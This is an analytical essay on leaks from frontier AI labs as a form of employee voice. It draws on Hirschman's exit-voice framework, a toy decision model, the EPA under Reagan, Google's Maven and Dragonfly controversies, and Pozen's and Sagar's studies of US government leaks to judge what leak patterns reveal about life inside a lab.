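# Leaks from AI labs as employee voice, and what leak patterns reveal

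## What counts as a leak from an AI lab?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish a good deal about their products, but much less about how they make decisions, what went wrong in testing, or what their own researchers think. Some of this gets out anyway because people who work there tell reporters. An outsider who wants to know whether a lab's safety staff are losing arguments to its product teams often has few other sources.

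People use the word "leak" loosely. Kielbowicz (2006), in *The Role of News Leaks in Governance*, notes that it originally meant a source's inadvertent slip and only later came to mean a calculated release to reporters by someone who stays unnamed. Headline writers still use it for both. Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, begins his study of the US government with anonymous disclosures of confidential information to the press, but warns that the term covers a wide range of practices.

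### Four marks of a leak

In the narrow sense, a leak occurs when an insider deliberately gives internal information to someone outside the lab without permission, usually on condition of anonymity.

An insider is someone who has the information because the lab gave them access to it, which includes employees and contractors but not hackers. People who have just left are harder to classify. They remember what they learned and may still have documents, and a reporter who cites "people familiar with the matter" seldom makes clear whether those people still work at the lab. A disclosure is deliberate if the person meant the outsider to have the information, so a misaddressed email is not a leak, however much it reveals.

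Deciding what counts as a leak is difficult mostly because it is often unclear whether the disclosure was permitted. A press officer briefs reporters as part of the job, but a senior manager may talk to a journalist with informal approval that nobody writes down. Pozen coined the word "pleak" for disclosures that are neither fully authorised nor fully unauthorised, and he argues that they make up much of what people call leaking in the US government. Permission is probably not much clearer at a company whose founders, executives and investors all know journalists.

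Leakers are usually anonymous, but anonymity is not a fifth mark of a leak, since some leakers later identify themselves. Anonymity does limit what anyone can learn from a leak, because readers cannot judge the motive without knowing the source. A reference entry from the publisher Salem Press lists ego, currying favour with journalists and settling grudges among the possible motives, none of which has much to do with how a lab treats its staff.

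### What resembles a leak

A plant is a disclosure that looks like a leak but that the leadership arranged or approved. According to Salem Press, decision makers do this to shape opinion, to release bad news without taking the blame, or to see how the public reacts before they announce a policy. AI labs have the same reasons, and they also want to impress investors and recruits. A well-executed plant reads like a leak because the reporter attributes both to an unnamed person with knowledge of the plans.

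Whistleblowing is reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A leak is defined by the lack of permission, so one act can be both. An engineer who tells a newspaper about a concealed safety failure, hoping that publicity will force a repair, is arguably doing both. If she takes the same facts to a regulator, she is not leaking, even if she asked nobody's permission, because the lab has no right to decide whether she may. Writers on AI often blur this distinction. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, for example, discusses OpenAI's whistleblower policy and raises the worry that staff may not feel "assured enough to leak".

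Other objections are public. In July 2026 more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown in the most advanced development, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Resignation statements can be public too. When Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, left in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", in a statement reproduced in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That was internal information, but Leike put his name to it and readers knew what job he had held.

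Accidental exposure needs no discloser at all: a badly configured server or a careless upload puts internal material where strangers can find it.

Theft of trade secrets is harder to separate from leaking, because an employee who sells a training method to a rival satisfies all four marks. The difference is that a reporter wants information in order to publish it, while a rival or a spy wants it because hardly anyone else has it. A leaker therefore expects the information to become public, whereas a thief hopes it never does. Thefts therefore mostly stay out of the news until a company or a prosecutor brings a case, so a lack of news coverage is poor evidence that nobody is stealing.

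### What labs keep secret, and by what means

Some of these secrets deserve protection. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Descriptions of a lab's defences help anyone who wants to get past them. A training technique that took a year to find is worth most before competitors know it, and a lab that expects its unreleased research to leak has less reason to fund it.

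People who worry about AI risk often want more secrecy of this kind. While a researcher at OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about the need to secure weights and algorithmic secrets against espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. By his own account, summarised in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident, and the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so. Sharing the memo was not a leak under the definition above, because the board is part of the company.

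Labs also keep embarrassing information secret, such as failed safety tests, quarrels among executives, and broken promises of resources. A broadly worded contract can cover these as firmly as it covers model weights, so employees have to work out for themselves which secrets really matter.

AI labs restrict what employees can say mainly through two kinds of contract. A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement, forbids people to share internal information, even if it is flattering. A non-disparagement agreement forbids current or former employees to criticise the company, even if they reveal no secrets. A researcher who has signed both would break only the confidentiality agreement by telling a friend at a rival lab that the next model is superb. If she resigned and posted that the management is reckless, without giving details, she would be violating only the non-disparagement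 agreement.

OpenAI has faced objections to both its non-disparagement and its non-disclosure terms. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, its exit papers contained non-disparagement clauses that could threaten departing employees' equity, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to revise them after a backlash in 2024. In July of that year, insiders objected that its non-disclosure terms appeared to make staff seek permission before raising concerns with regulators. Transformer reports that OpenAI denied ever trying to bar such disclosures and published its whistleblowing policy a few months later. Also in 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer called the signatories whistleblowers in its headline, *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

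These contracts affect how much gets out and in what form. If an employee cannot criticise a lab under her own name, she calls a reporter anonymously or stays silent when she might otherwise have written an open letter.

### Sorting four disclosures from 2026

Journalists or readers could call any of the following a leak, and for the first of them the headline did.

| Disclosure | Insider? | Deliberate? | Without permission? | Outside recipient? | Best description |
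|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's unpublished files and Claude Code source, March | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, anyone who looked | Accidental exposure |
| Anthropic employees' views in The New York Times, June | Apparently | Apparently | Unclear | Yes | Probably a leak |
| OpenAI memo in NPR's hands, October | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Official release |
| Letter from three dismissed OpenAI researchers, October | No longer | Yes | Yes, but signed | Yes, the public | Open letter |

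Anthropic had two accidents in quick succession. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to the company's blog were open to anyone who knew how to request them. Its website's content system made every upload public unless somebody marked it private, and nobody had done so for some documents. Most of the files seem to have been discarded banners and logos, but others described a retreat for the heads of large European companies and an unreleased model that Anthropic's drafts called its most capable yet. The company blamed "human error" and closed the gap after Fortune, Nolan's magazine, contacted it.

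The second accident came five days later. While releasing an update to its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic uploaded the full source code to a platform where developers share software, instead of only the finished version. The leak contained around 500,000 lines across roughly 1,900 files (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). It exposed the "harness", the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other tools and supplies some of its guardrails, but no model weights. Competitors could study the harness to improve their own products. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security firm LayerX, told Nolan that such details might also help sophisticated attackers work around safeguards. Paz thought someone had taken a shortcut past the normal release checks, but Anthropic denied this.

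This was by far the largest of the four disclosures by volume, and it fits the older sense of "leak" as a slip well. It is evidence about Anthropic's release procedures but not about whether its employees are content, since none of them chose to disclose anything.

In the June case, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to two new models, and the company responded by withdrawing them from everyone. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Employees and Industry Experts Allege Trump's Model Meddling is Targeted* relays New York Times reporting that some employees were convinced the administration was trying to harm their business. A newspaper usually learns what employees think because one of them, or a colleague, talks to a reporter. If that person talked without permission, the case has all four marks of a leak. It was a plant if the company approved, and the complaint did suit a company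 that was publicly disputing the order. Gizmodo mentions no such approval, so a leak seems likelier.

In October NPR quoted an internal OpenAI memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." NPR told its audience that OpenAI had supplied the memo, which otherwise would have looked like a leak because it was an internal document with an anonymous author. If OpenAI had asked for anonymity and NPR had agreed to write only that it had "seen" the memo, the memo would have been a plant, and readers could not have told it from a leak.

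The memo concerned three people whom OpenAI had just dismissed from its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. On 8 October they published a four-page letter about their dismissal. They addressed it to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports, and urged the company to keep its models open to monitoring and to let outside evaluators in. This is the hardest of the four cases to classify, because they had been insiders a week or so earlier and were describing internal events, but they had left the company and they signed the letter. In addition, OpenAI publicly objected to their conduct before the dismissal rather than to the letter. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company accuses them of breaking "clear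 policies on handling sensitive information".

A true leak may well lie behind an article that The Information, a technology news site, published on 1 September about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three fired employees deny being the source. Korbak's case also shows how hard it can be to tell what an employee has permission to share. He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the research organisation that the company had asked to audit a security incident, and he says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI told NPR that the three had mishandled information in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company has not disclosed the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether Korbak exceeded his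 permission.

### The inference from leaks to life inside

Only the June report seems to have come from a leak, and in it the employees complained about Washington, not Anthropic's management. Someone who counted headlines would have got the wrong number of leaks for the year and quite possibly misunderstood what that number meant.

People infer what life is like inside a lab from how much it leaks, and that inference needs testing. If a lab leaks constantly, they suppose that its staff have lost faith in the leadership or cannot get a hearing internally. If it hardly leaks, they suppose that the staff are content, though frightened staff would also leak little. Pozen found that observers of the US government often see its leaks as a sign of institutional failure. He disagrees, arguing that officials tolerate leaks largely because leaks are useful to them. AI labs are younger and smaller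 than a government and have different reasons for secrecy, so his explanation may not apply to them.

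## When is leaking a form of employee voice?

An outsider can infer discontent from a leak only if discontented employees are the ones who leak, and those employees have other options. The usual starting point for thinking about those options is the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970).

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman began with an organisation that gets worse at what it does, or starts doing something its members object to, but could still be put right. A member who notices can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice. An employer who loses ten engineers in a month knows that something is wrong but may have to guess what. If an engineer stays and objects, the employer also hears the reason.

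Voice takes more effort than exit, has no effect unless someone responds, and is harder to define. *When Voice Matters* (Bashshur and Oc, 2015), a review of research on what happens when employees speak up, repeats Hirschman's admission that the concept is "messy" and runs from "faint grumbling to violent protest".

Easy exit weakens voice because people with a good alternative find it easier to leave than to argue. Those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would have been the most persistent critics. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, whose most demanding customers switched to lorries when the service got worse. The railways lost the people most likely to fight for improvements, and public money covered the lost revenue, so managers felt little pressure from either complaints or departures. AI researchers whom several rival labs would readily hire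 are in much the same position as those customers.

*Quitting in Protest*, a study of US civil servants under presidents whose policies they dislike, gives a different account of who leaves first. Its formal model predicts that officials with moderate views are the most likely to resign. Those with more extreme views may stay in the hope of shaping policy under the next president. If labs work the same way, the employees who stay and could leak may include some of the strongest objectors. But a chief executive has no fixed term, so waiting is less likely to succeed in a lab than in a government department.

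A loyal member of an organisation will put up with more before leaving, and will often use the extra time to press for change. Her threat to resign also carries more weight, because others know she would rather stay. In Hirschman's account, loyalty therefore strengthens voice most where people could easily leave but would prefer not to.

Employees may put off leaving a lab even if they feel no loyalty to it. They often receive part of their pay as equity that becomes theirs over several years, so anyone who resigns early gives some of it up. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an engineer stays because she believes in the company or because she is waiting for her shares.

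Workplace studies do not fit the theory perfectly. In a study of 499 restaurant managers, *Quitting before leaving* (Burris, Detert and Chiaburu, 2008) found that those who intended to leave spoke up less, while emotional commitment to the company did not predict speaking up. The paper argues that people do not simply choose between exit and voice, because already feeling detached from the company affects whether they speak up. An employee may therefore stop raising objections with managers months before resigning.

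### The fourth response

Some discontented people neither leave nor object. In the early 1980s Dan Farrell and Caryl Rusbult added a fourth response, neglect, to Hirschman's exit, voice and loyalty. People who respond this way put in less effort and stop caring whether the work is good. Farrell and Rusbult sorted the four responses by whether each is active or passive and whether it helps or harms the relationship. Exit is active and harmful, voice is active and helpful, and neglect is passive and harmful. Loyalty, the passive and helpful response, became waiting patiently for things to improve, whereas Hirschman had treated it as an attachment that affects the choice between exit and voice.

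In *Bureaucratic responses to antibureaucratic administrations*, Lowery and Rusbult built a general model of how federal employees respond to dissatisfaction and tested it on government staff surveys from 1979 and 1980, around the election of Ronald Reagan. In business research, Allen and Tüselmann (2009) argue in *All powerful voice?* that studies of voice should routinely cover the other three responses too. Employees who think badly of the channels their employer provides may react in several ways that hurt the firm. A lab that sets up a hotline nobody trusts might receive few complaints and see the effects in resignations or slack work instead.

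Silence is narrower than neglect because it means only withholding a concern. An employee can stay silent while working as hard as ever, or neglect her work while still complaining.

### Where leaking fits

Leaking looks like voice if the leaker wants the lab to change, except that she speaks anonymously and to people outside the lab. It is not exit, because she has not resigned.

A leak can count as voice even though it goes to people outside the organisation. Bashshur and Oc describe Hirschman's concept of voice as directed at a higher authority, and they broaden it to cover targets inside or outside the organisation, including through whistleblowing. But Hirschman's 1970 definition already included protests meant to mobilise public opinion. Golden's *What Motivates Bureaucrats?* (2000), a study of US civil servants under Reagan, lists leaking as a form of voice, alongside open argument,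 whistleblowing and deliberate delay.

Anonymity matters more, because it removes most of what makes voice effective. Managers can question a named objector and ask what she would do instead, and she can bargain with them or threaten to resign. An anonymous leaker cannot threaten to resign without revealing who she is, and her managers cannot tell whether she speaks for herself or for fifty colleagues. She depends entirely on how other people, such as customers, politicians or co-workers, react to the story.

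The remaining condition is purpose. Bashshur and Oc insist that voice is an attempt to change an objectionable state of affairs, so they exclude mere complaining from their review. An employee who tells a reporter the name of the next model because he enjoys having inside knowledge has leaked, but he has not objected to anything. Leaking is voice when a current employee objects to something the lab does and discloses information in the hope that the outside reaction will change it. The same disclosure made a week after resigning is exit followed by protest. Jan Leike's public statement on leaving OpenAI is an example, though he made it under his own name.

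Hirschman expected loyalty to encourage voice, but many employees regard taking a complaint outside the organization as a betrayal. In experiments by Dungan, Waytz and Young, people prompted to value fairness were more willing to report wrongdoing than people prompted to value loyalty. *The Sound of Silence* (2016), a white paper on whistleblowing from Canada's Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, describes this work and adds that people recalling a time they had kept quiet put loyalty first. Loyalty probably makes employees more willing to argue with their managers and less willing to contact a newspaper.

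### A model of the choice

Simple arithmetic shows how the same objection can lead to different acts. Suppose an employee thinks her lab is about to release a model too early. She can speak up inside, leak, resign or say nothing, and she values each act as follows:

value of an act = chance that it changes the decision × worth of the change − expected cost

Suppose the change is worth 100 to her, in arbitrary units. Speaking up inside has a 30% chance of working, and the effort and awkwardness take away 5, so it is worth 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 25. Leaking has a 40% chance of working, because publicity is hard to ignore, but the lab has a 10% chance of catching her, which would be a loss of 200. Leaking is therefore worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 20. Resigning is worth 10, since she has another offer and would be glad to leave, and silence is worth 0. She speaks up inside because that option is worth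 the most to her.

Now let the lab change around her, one step at a time, with each change staying in place when the next one comes.

| Situation | Speak inside | Leak | Resign | Stay silent | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25 | 20 | 10 | 0 | Speak inside |
| Inside objections work only 10% of the time | 5 | 20 | 10 | 0 | Leak |
| Chance of detection rises to 25% | 5 | −10 | 10 | 0 | Resign |
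| Unvested equity makes resigning worth −50, and speaking up costs 15 | −5 | −10 | −50 | 0 | Stay silent |

Her discontent about the release was the same in every row, but only the second row contains a leak. An observer who counted leaks might well have concluded that the lab's employees were unhappy for a while and then recovered.

Small changes can make leaking more attractive than speaking up. In the first situation, this happens once the chance of succeeding internally drops below 25% or the risk of detection drops below 7.5%. A manager who stops answering objections can therefore cause leaks even if no one becomes angrier about the underlying decision.

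Stronger feelings still make leaking more likely. If the change is worth 200 to the employee, then in the first situation leaking is worth 60 and speaking up 55, so she leaks straight away. In the last situation leaking is worth 0.4 × 200 − 0.25 × 200 = 30, so she leaks there too, although a colleague who cares less stays silent. When a lab has made both objecting and leaking dangerous, anyone who still leaks probably cares a great deal or has misjudged the danger.

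Survey answers suggest that employees consider both whether speaking up would work and the risk to themselves. A Canadian government survey, cited by the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, asked public servants who had seen inappropriate behaviour at work and done nothing why they had not acted. About 54% thought that speaking up would make no difference, and 45% feared reprisal. Much of the behaviour was harassment, which is very different from the release of an AI model, but I see no obvious reason why engineers would ignore either consideration.

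The model leaves out at least two things. The first is that people often try several of the four acts in turn rather than choosing only one. An employee who argues against a release in a meeting on Monday is an obvious suspect when the story appears on Friday, so speaking up first makes leaking riskier. Someone who expects to lose the argument might then skip it and go straight to a reporter. The second omission is that other employees might act. If forty people share the objection, each can hope that someone else will take the risk, so a widely shared concern may take longer to leak than one held by a single employee.

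Being ignored may also do harm beyond making objections unlikely to succeed. Bashshur and Oc review experiments by Folger and colleagues in which people who received an unfair share judged the process less fair if they had spoken and been ignored than if nobody had asked for their views. This suggests that a lab that invites objections and then ignores them could end up with angrier staff than one that never asks.

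### Do people try inside first?

If most leakers have already objected inside the lab, a leak is a sign that the internal route failed, but we can infer much less about that route if they go straight to reporters.

Most of the evidence comes from research on whistleblowing. Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, whose definition most researchers use, have long held that whistleblowers usually start with someone inside the organisation. Large surveys support them. A team led by A. J. Brown surveyed 7,663 Australian public servants in 118 agencies. Of those who had reported wrongdoing, about 97% had first done so internally, and around nine in ten never reported it outside their agency.

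American companies show a similar pattern. The Ethics Resource Center, a non-profit, asked roughly 4,700 workers about misconduct in its 2011 National Business Ethics Survey. Of those who had reported it, 18% had at some point gone outside the company, and 84% of that group had first reported it internally. About 2% of those who reported misconduct told only outsiders.

These figures make it likely that an employee who leaks out of concern has already raised the concern at work, if only with her manager, but they do not settle the matter for AI labs. The surveys covered people who had seen misconduct, and a researcher who thinks a release is premature may have no broken rule to report. In such surveys, most of the outsiders people report to are regulators, police or other authorities, and few are journalists. People also like to remember that they went through the proper channels, so the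 surveys may overstate how often they did.

Speaking up internally can also hurt an employee's career, which may explain why some people don't do it. Bashshur and Oc describe a study by Seibert, Kraimer and Crant, who expected employees who spoke up to do better in their careers but found that they got fewer promotions and smaller pay rises. The researchers suspected the cause was pointing out problems without offering solutions. This could be a particular risk for safety staff, who often have to find problems before anyone knows how to solve them.

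### Civil servants under Reagan

Golden studied leaking alongside everything else that unhappy employees did. She interviewed 70 current and former career officials, nearly all senior, in four US agencies whose policies Reagan had set out to reverse. She chose his presidency because existing theory predicted fierce resistance to it, but she found that most of these officials complied.

Leaks were rare among them, even at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which seemed the most likely place for a revolt. Anne Gorsuch, whom Reagan appointed to run it in 1981, cut back enforcement and disliked hearing objections, and her team drew up "hit lists" of officials to demote or transfer. Most of the 21 EPA officials whom Golden interviewed said they had neither argued nor leaked. One recalled hearing alarming things in meetings but told Golden, "It's not my job to talk to reporters." Several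 others "hunkered down" and waited for Gorsuch to go. Golden classes much of this as neglect, by which she means cooperation without conviction, a milder sense of the word than Farrell's and Rusbult's.

Three less senior EPA employees, Hugh Kaufman, William Sanjour and Adrian Gross, behaved very differently. Kaufman objected that the agency was spending its toxic waste cleanup money badly and too slowly, and Gross, a scientist, objected to decisions on pesticides. All three first put their case to their superiors in writing. When that failed, Kaufman passed internal documents to The New York Times and appeared on television, Sanjour helped environmental groups, and Gross testified to Congress. The whistleblowing surveys would lead us to expect this order, with internal objections coming before external ones.

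Their disclosures helped start congressional investigations that ended with the resignations of Gorsuch and one of her assistant administrators. Golden points out that three people had made an agency of thousands appear to be in open rebellion, while most of their colleagues were doing what they were told.

One official told Golden that Gorsuch kept things so closed that "people rebelled and leaked", whereas her successor, William Ruckelshaus, ran the agency openly and removed the need to leak. Open argument did return under Ruckelshaus, and the senior officials reported no leaking among themselves. But Kaufman and Sanjour, who had also blown the whistle under earlier administrations, kept leaking, so being able to argue openly did not satisfy everyone.

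Golden relied heavily on what officials told her about themselves, mostly in 1990 and 1991, years after the events. People may not admit to leaking even when promised anonymity. Her precautions included asking officials about their colleagues and interviewing former officials, and one official was frank enough to confess to perjury. But her interviewees tended to say that any trouble had been in some other office. I trust her finding that leaks were uncommon at the top more than any particular person's denial.

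Her results may also not carry over fully to AI labs. Many of the officials complied because they thought an elected president was entitled to set policy, whether or not they agreed with it, and the head of an AI lab is not elected. Lab employees may feel bound by a contract or a shared mission, and some joined because they thought the mission included refusing certain things. On the other hand, federal law helped Kaufman and Sanjour keep their jobs, and an engineer who gives documents to a newspaper can expect much less protection.

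### Maven and Dragonfly

In 2018 employees of Google, which owns the AI lab DeepMind, used leaks and open protest against two projects within a few months. One was Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Some staff had already been arguing about Google's involvement on internal mailing lists when Gizmodo reported it in March. In April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to withdraw Google from the project, and about a dozen later resigned in protest.

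Leaks continued alongside the letter. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million. Leaked internal emails put it at $15 million initially and showed that executives hoped it would grow to as much as $250 million a year. On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and that news leaked within hours. A week later Google published a set of AI principles that ruled out work on weapons, a promise it dropped in 2025.

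The leaks alone probably did not change Google's decision. Thousands of signatures and a dozen resignations would have worried any company that competes for engineers. The leaks brought in an outside audience, and the leaked emails gave staff a figure to compare with the one Greene had given them. The signatures showed Pichai how many people objected, which anonymous disclosures could not do.

Leaking mattered more in the second case. Dragonfly was a plan for a search engine that would meet the Chinese government's censorship rules, and only a few hundred of Google's tens of thousands of employees knew about it. On 1 August The Intercept, an online news outlet, revealed the plan using internal documents. About 1,400 employees then signed a letter saying they needed more information to make ethical decisions about their work. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned over the project, and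 in November other employees published an open letter under their names. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended Dragonfly.

Most staff could not have objected to Dragonfly before the leak because they did not know about it. One insider's disclosure let others object inside the company, whereas internal objections usually come before a leak. The leak also exposed Google to criticism from politicians and human rights groups, and its privacy staff had complained that the project team withheld information from them. Nobody outside the company can say which of these pressures mattered most. But there would have been no letter in August without the leak, which makes Dragonfly the better example of leaking as effective voice.

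Both cases were unusual in that the leakers' colleagues said openly what they wanted, so readers had little doubt about why documents were appearing in the press. When documents leak from a lab and no employees sign a public statement, the reason is much harder to identify.

### Vanity, rivalry and revenge

Sceptics can reply that Maven and Dragonfly make leaking look better than it often is, since people also leak out of vanity, rivalry or spite. Golden reports some evidence for this at the EPA, where colleagues of the most determined leakers saw them as publicity seekers, and one described Kaufman as "in it for his own purposes". Several officials also said that Reagan's appointees did much of the leaking, often to win fights with one another.

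I think the objection is right about some leaks but weaker than it seems for the rest. Kaufman may have enjoyed being on television, but he had also complained in writing about the toxic waste programme before he went to the press, and he wanted the agency to run it differently. Bashshur and Oc's definition of voice requires an intention to bring about change, but it doesn't have to be the only intention. Kaufman's colleagues were also hardly neutral judges, since some of them believed the leaks had hurt their careers.

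Leaks driven by rivalry are harder to classify. John Daniel, an aide to Gorsuch, leaked to The New York Times to help her in a dispute with the White House budget director. Daniel was an insider trying to change a government decision through the press, so his leak was a kind of voice, although he was taking his boss's side. If Gorsuch approved, it was also a plant by the EPA's leadership. Similarly, an executive who leaks a rival's plan in order to stop it wants the lab to change course, but his leak is poor evidence that ordinary staff are unhappy or have no way to be heard, because executives can already make themselves heard.

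A leak motivated only by vanity or revenge is not voice, since the leaker would be content for the lab to carry on as before. Readers who do not know the source can still look for evidence of motive in what was leaked and when. A safety memo leaked a week before a launch gives people a chance to stop it, even if the source also dislikes the head of product. I would not count an account of who shouted at whom in a meeting, leaked a month after the launch, as voice without some other reason, because by then there is nothing to stop.

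## What has research on government leaks found?

Most of what researchers know about leakers' motives comes from studying the US government, where leaks are frequent and many former officials have described their part in them.

### Six reasons to leak

In *The Government/Press Connection* (1984), Stephen Hess sorted leaks by what the leaker wants. Pozen notes that later writers have largely kept his categories. The table below gives an invented example of each type, with an assessment of whether such a leak would be a sign of discontent with the people in charge.

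| Type | What the leaker wants | Example | Sign of discontent with the leadership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | To help, hurt or change a plan | An official reveals the true cost of a weapon she wants cancelled | Sometimes, but supporters of a plan leak too |
| Ego | To feel important | An aide describes a meeting to show that he was in it | No |
| Goodwill | To earn a reporter's favour | A deputy hands over a small exclusive and hopes for kind coverage later | No |
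| Animus | To settle a grudge or embarrass someone | An adviser passes on a rival's travel expenses | Only if the target is a leader |
| Trial balloon | To test the reaction to an idea | A minister's staff mention a tax rise before deciding on it | No, since leaders are usually behind it |
| Whistleblowing | To expose an abuse | An auditor sends a newspaper proof of falsified safety tests | Yes |

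Only whistleblowing and some policy leaks are voice in Hirschman's sense. Hess suspected that ego was the most common motive for leaking. Whistleblowing was the only type of leak he associated mainly with career staff. Former officials give policy a larger role in their own accounts, perhaps because it is a more respectable motive than ego.

Pozen adds two kinds of policy leak. In an "internecine" leak, one agency or faction uses the press against another, and in a "counter-leak" somebody answers an earlier disclosure with a new one. A single quarrel between two departments can therefore produce several leaks, although no more people are unhappy than before. He also warns that some apparent leaks are just good reporting, where a journalist pieces together public documents and outside sources and angry officials then look for a leaker.

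### Leaks from the top

The best evidence on how many officials leak is a survey from the mid-1980s. Martin Linsky and colleagues at Harvard's Kennedy School sent it to hundreds of current and former officials ranked assistant secretary or above, along with a few members of Congress. Of those who replied, 42% said they had at least once felt it appropriate to leak information to the press. Linsky took these answers as admissions of leaking and thought the true figure was probably higher.

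Only about half of the officials replied. At least 21% of these very senior people had leaked, even if none of those who didn't reply ever had, and the share would be 71% if all of them had. The survey also did not ask about classified information in particular, so it covers harmless gossip as well as military secrets.

The reasons they gave most often were to correct false or misleading information, to draw attention to an issue or a policy option, and to build support outside government. An official could do any of these without being unhappy with the president.

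Golden's career officials, who served in the same decade, told her that they hardly ever leaked and that Reagan's appointees often did. Linsky's results make their account more plausible. Pozen argues that senior appointees have more to gain from leaking. They meet reporters often, have newsworthy information, and will leave government in a few years anyway, while career staff have fewer contacts and more to lose.

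The largest disclosures are an exception. Chelsea Manning, a young soldier, gave the website WikiLeaks 250,000 diplomatic cables, and Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave newspapers a vast number of files from the National Security Agency (NSA). Pozen suggests that junior people need documents because reporters have little reason to believe them otherwise, whereas a cabinet member can be believed without them. A leak of documents is therefore somewhat stronger evidence that the source is a junior dissenter than a quotation from an unnamed official is.

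### Why leaders might want leaks

The Espionage Act of 1917 and related laws make almost any deliberate leak of classified information a crime, and presidents regularly demand enforcement. Yet in the 96 years between the Act and Pozen's 2013 study, prosecutors brought only about a dozen cases over leaks to the media. Pozen estimates that fewer than 0.3% of the leaks on record had led to an indictment.

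The usual explanation for why the government rarely punishes leakers is that they are hard to catch and awkward to try, since a trial may reveal more secrets. Pozen thinks this is partly right, but he points to several tools the government hardly uses. Prosecutors could subpoena reporters to identify their sources, but the Justice Department has restricted such subpoenas under its own rules since 1970. The FBI found suspects in 14 of the 26 leak investigations it opened between 2005 and 2009. In 1980 Congress passed a law that lets courts handle classified evidence more safely, but prosecutions did not noticeably rise. Agencies can also reprimand or dismiss a leaker without a trial. When Pozen asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Departments of Energy, State and the Treasury for records of such penalties, they found none.

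He concludes that leaders could stop many more leaks but tolerate them because leaks are useful. They help officials communicate inside the government. For example, a cabinet member who cannot get past the president's aides can leak her memo so that the president reads it in the morning paper. Leaks can also build trust, since voters who expect abuses to come out eventually may be more willing to let a president act in secret. Members of Congress learn from leaks what agencies are doing without having to investigate, and journalists get exclusives.

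Pozen's most original argument is that plants, meaning disclosures the White House has approved, need to be "watered with leaks". He discusses news stories in which unnamed officials described CIA drone strikes in Yemen and said that the Yemeni government had consented. If the White House approved those disclosures, it defended the strikes to Americans without officially confirming them. Confirmation could have embarrassed Yemen's leaders and helped campaigners who were trying to obtain the records. Plants work only while readers can't be sure that the White House is the source, so they depend on unapproved leaks also appearing in the news.

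Unapproved leaks help the White House by making its plants harder to spot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose newspapers print 100 anonymous disclosures in a year, of which the White House planted 30 and nobody approved the other 70. A reader who cannot tell them apart should give each a 30% chance of being a plant. If the government then deters 60 of the 70 leakers, 30 of the remaining 40 disclosures are plants, and the chance rises to 75%. Readers would then have good reason to treat an unnamed official as a spokesman.

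Pozen distinguishes plants, leaks and the half-authorised "pleaks" in between by asking how close the speaker is to the president, how well the disclosure fits what the president wants, and whether the president would accept this person revealing it in this way. Snowden's disclosures score near zero on all three. A secretary of state who tells a reporter about a negotiation without asking the White House scores much higher, even if the president would have preferred silence.

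Leak investigations are risky for leaders because so many disclosures are partly approved, and nobody knows at the start how senior the officials involved are. A special prosecutor's inquiry into who had revealed a CIA officer's identity led to the resignation of Vice President Dick Cheney's chief of staff.

Leakers who are not prosecuted may still be punished. Officials told Pozen that superiors shout at suspects, leave them out of meetings, or push them into obscure jobs. Outsiders seldom see this, so a lack of prosecutions does not mean that leaking is safe.

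Pozen's evidence that the government leaves tools against leaks unused is stronger than his evidence for why. He interviewed roughly two dozen current and former officials, mainly lawyers and almost all anonymously. He admits that he cannot directly establish what many of the people involved intended. Leaders may benefit from leaks even if that is not why they tolerate them.

### Sagar's reply

The political scientist Rahul Sagar, in *Creaky Leviathan*, accepts much of this, including that leaders have reasons to tolerate plants and pleaks, but he doubts that they gain much by sparing people who leak against their wishes. An experienced observer can often spot a plant by asking whose interests it serves. Several commentators, for example, concluded that the White House was probably behind the drone stories. If plants are that easy to recognise, real leaks do not hide them very well.

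Sagar thinks that leaders hold back from punishing leakers mainly because enforcement is difficult and has harmful side effects. If prosecutors routinely subpoenaed American reporters, leakers would go to foreign newspapers, which have less reason to listen to Washington's requests for restraint. Lie detectors are unreliable and hurt morale. News organisations and civil liberties groups attack almost any attempt to punish a leaker, and find a receptive public because Americans distrust official secrecy. Sagar describes the executive branch as "unable and unwilling" to stop leaks. In explaining the unwillingness, Pozen stresses what leaders gain from leaks, while Sagar stresses what they would suffer for punishing leakers.

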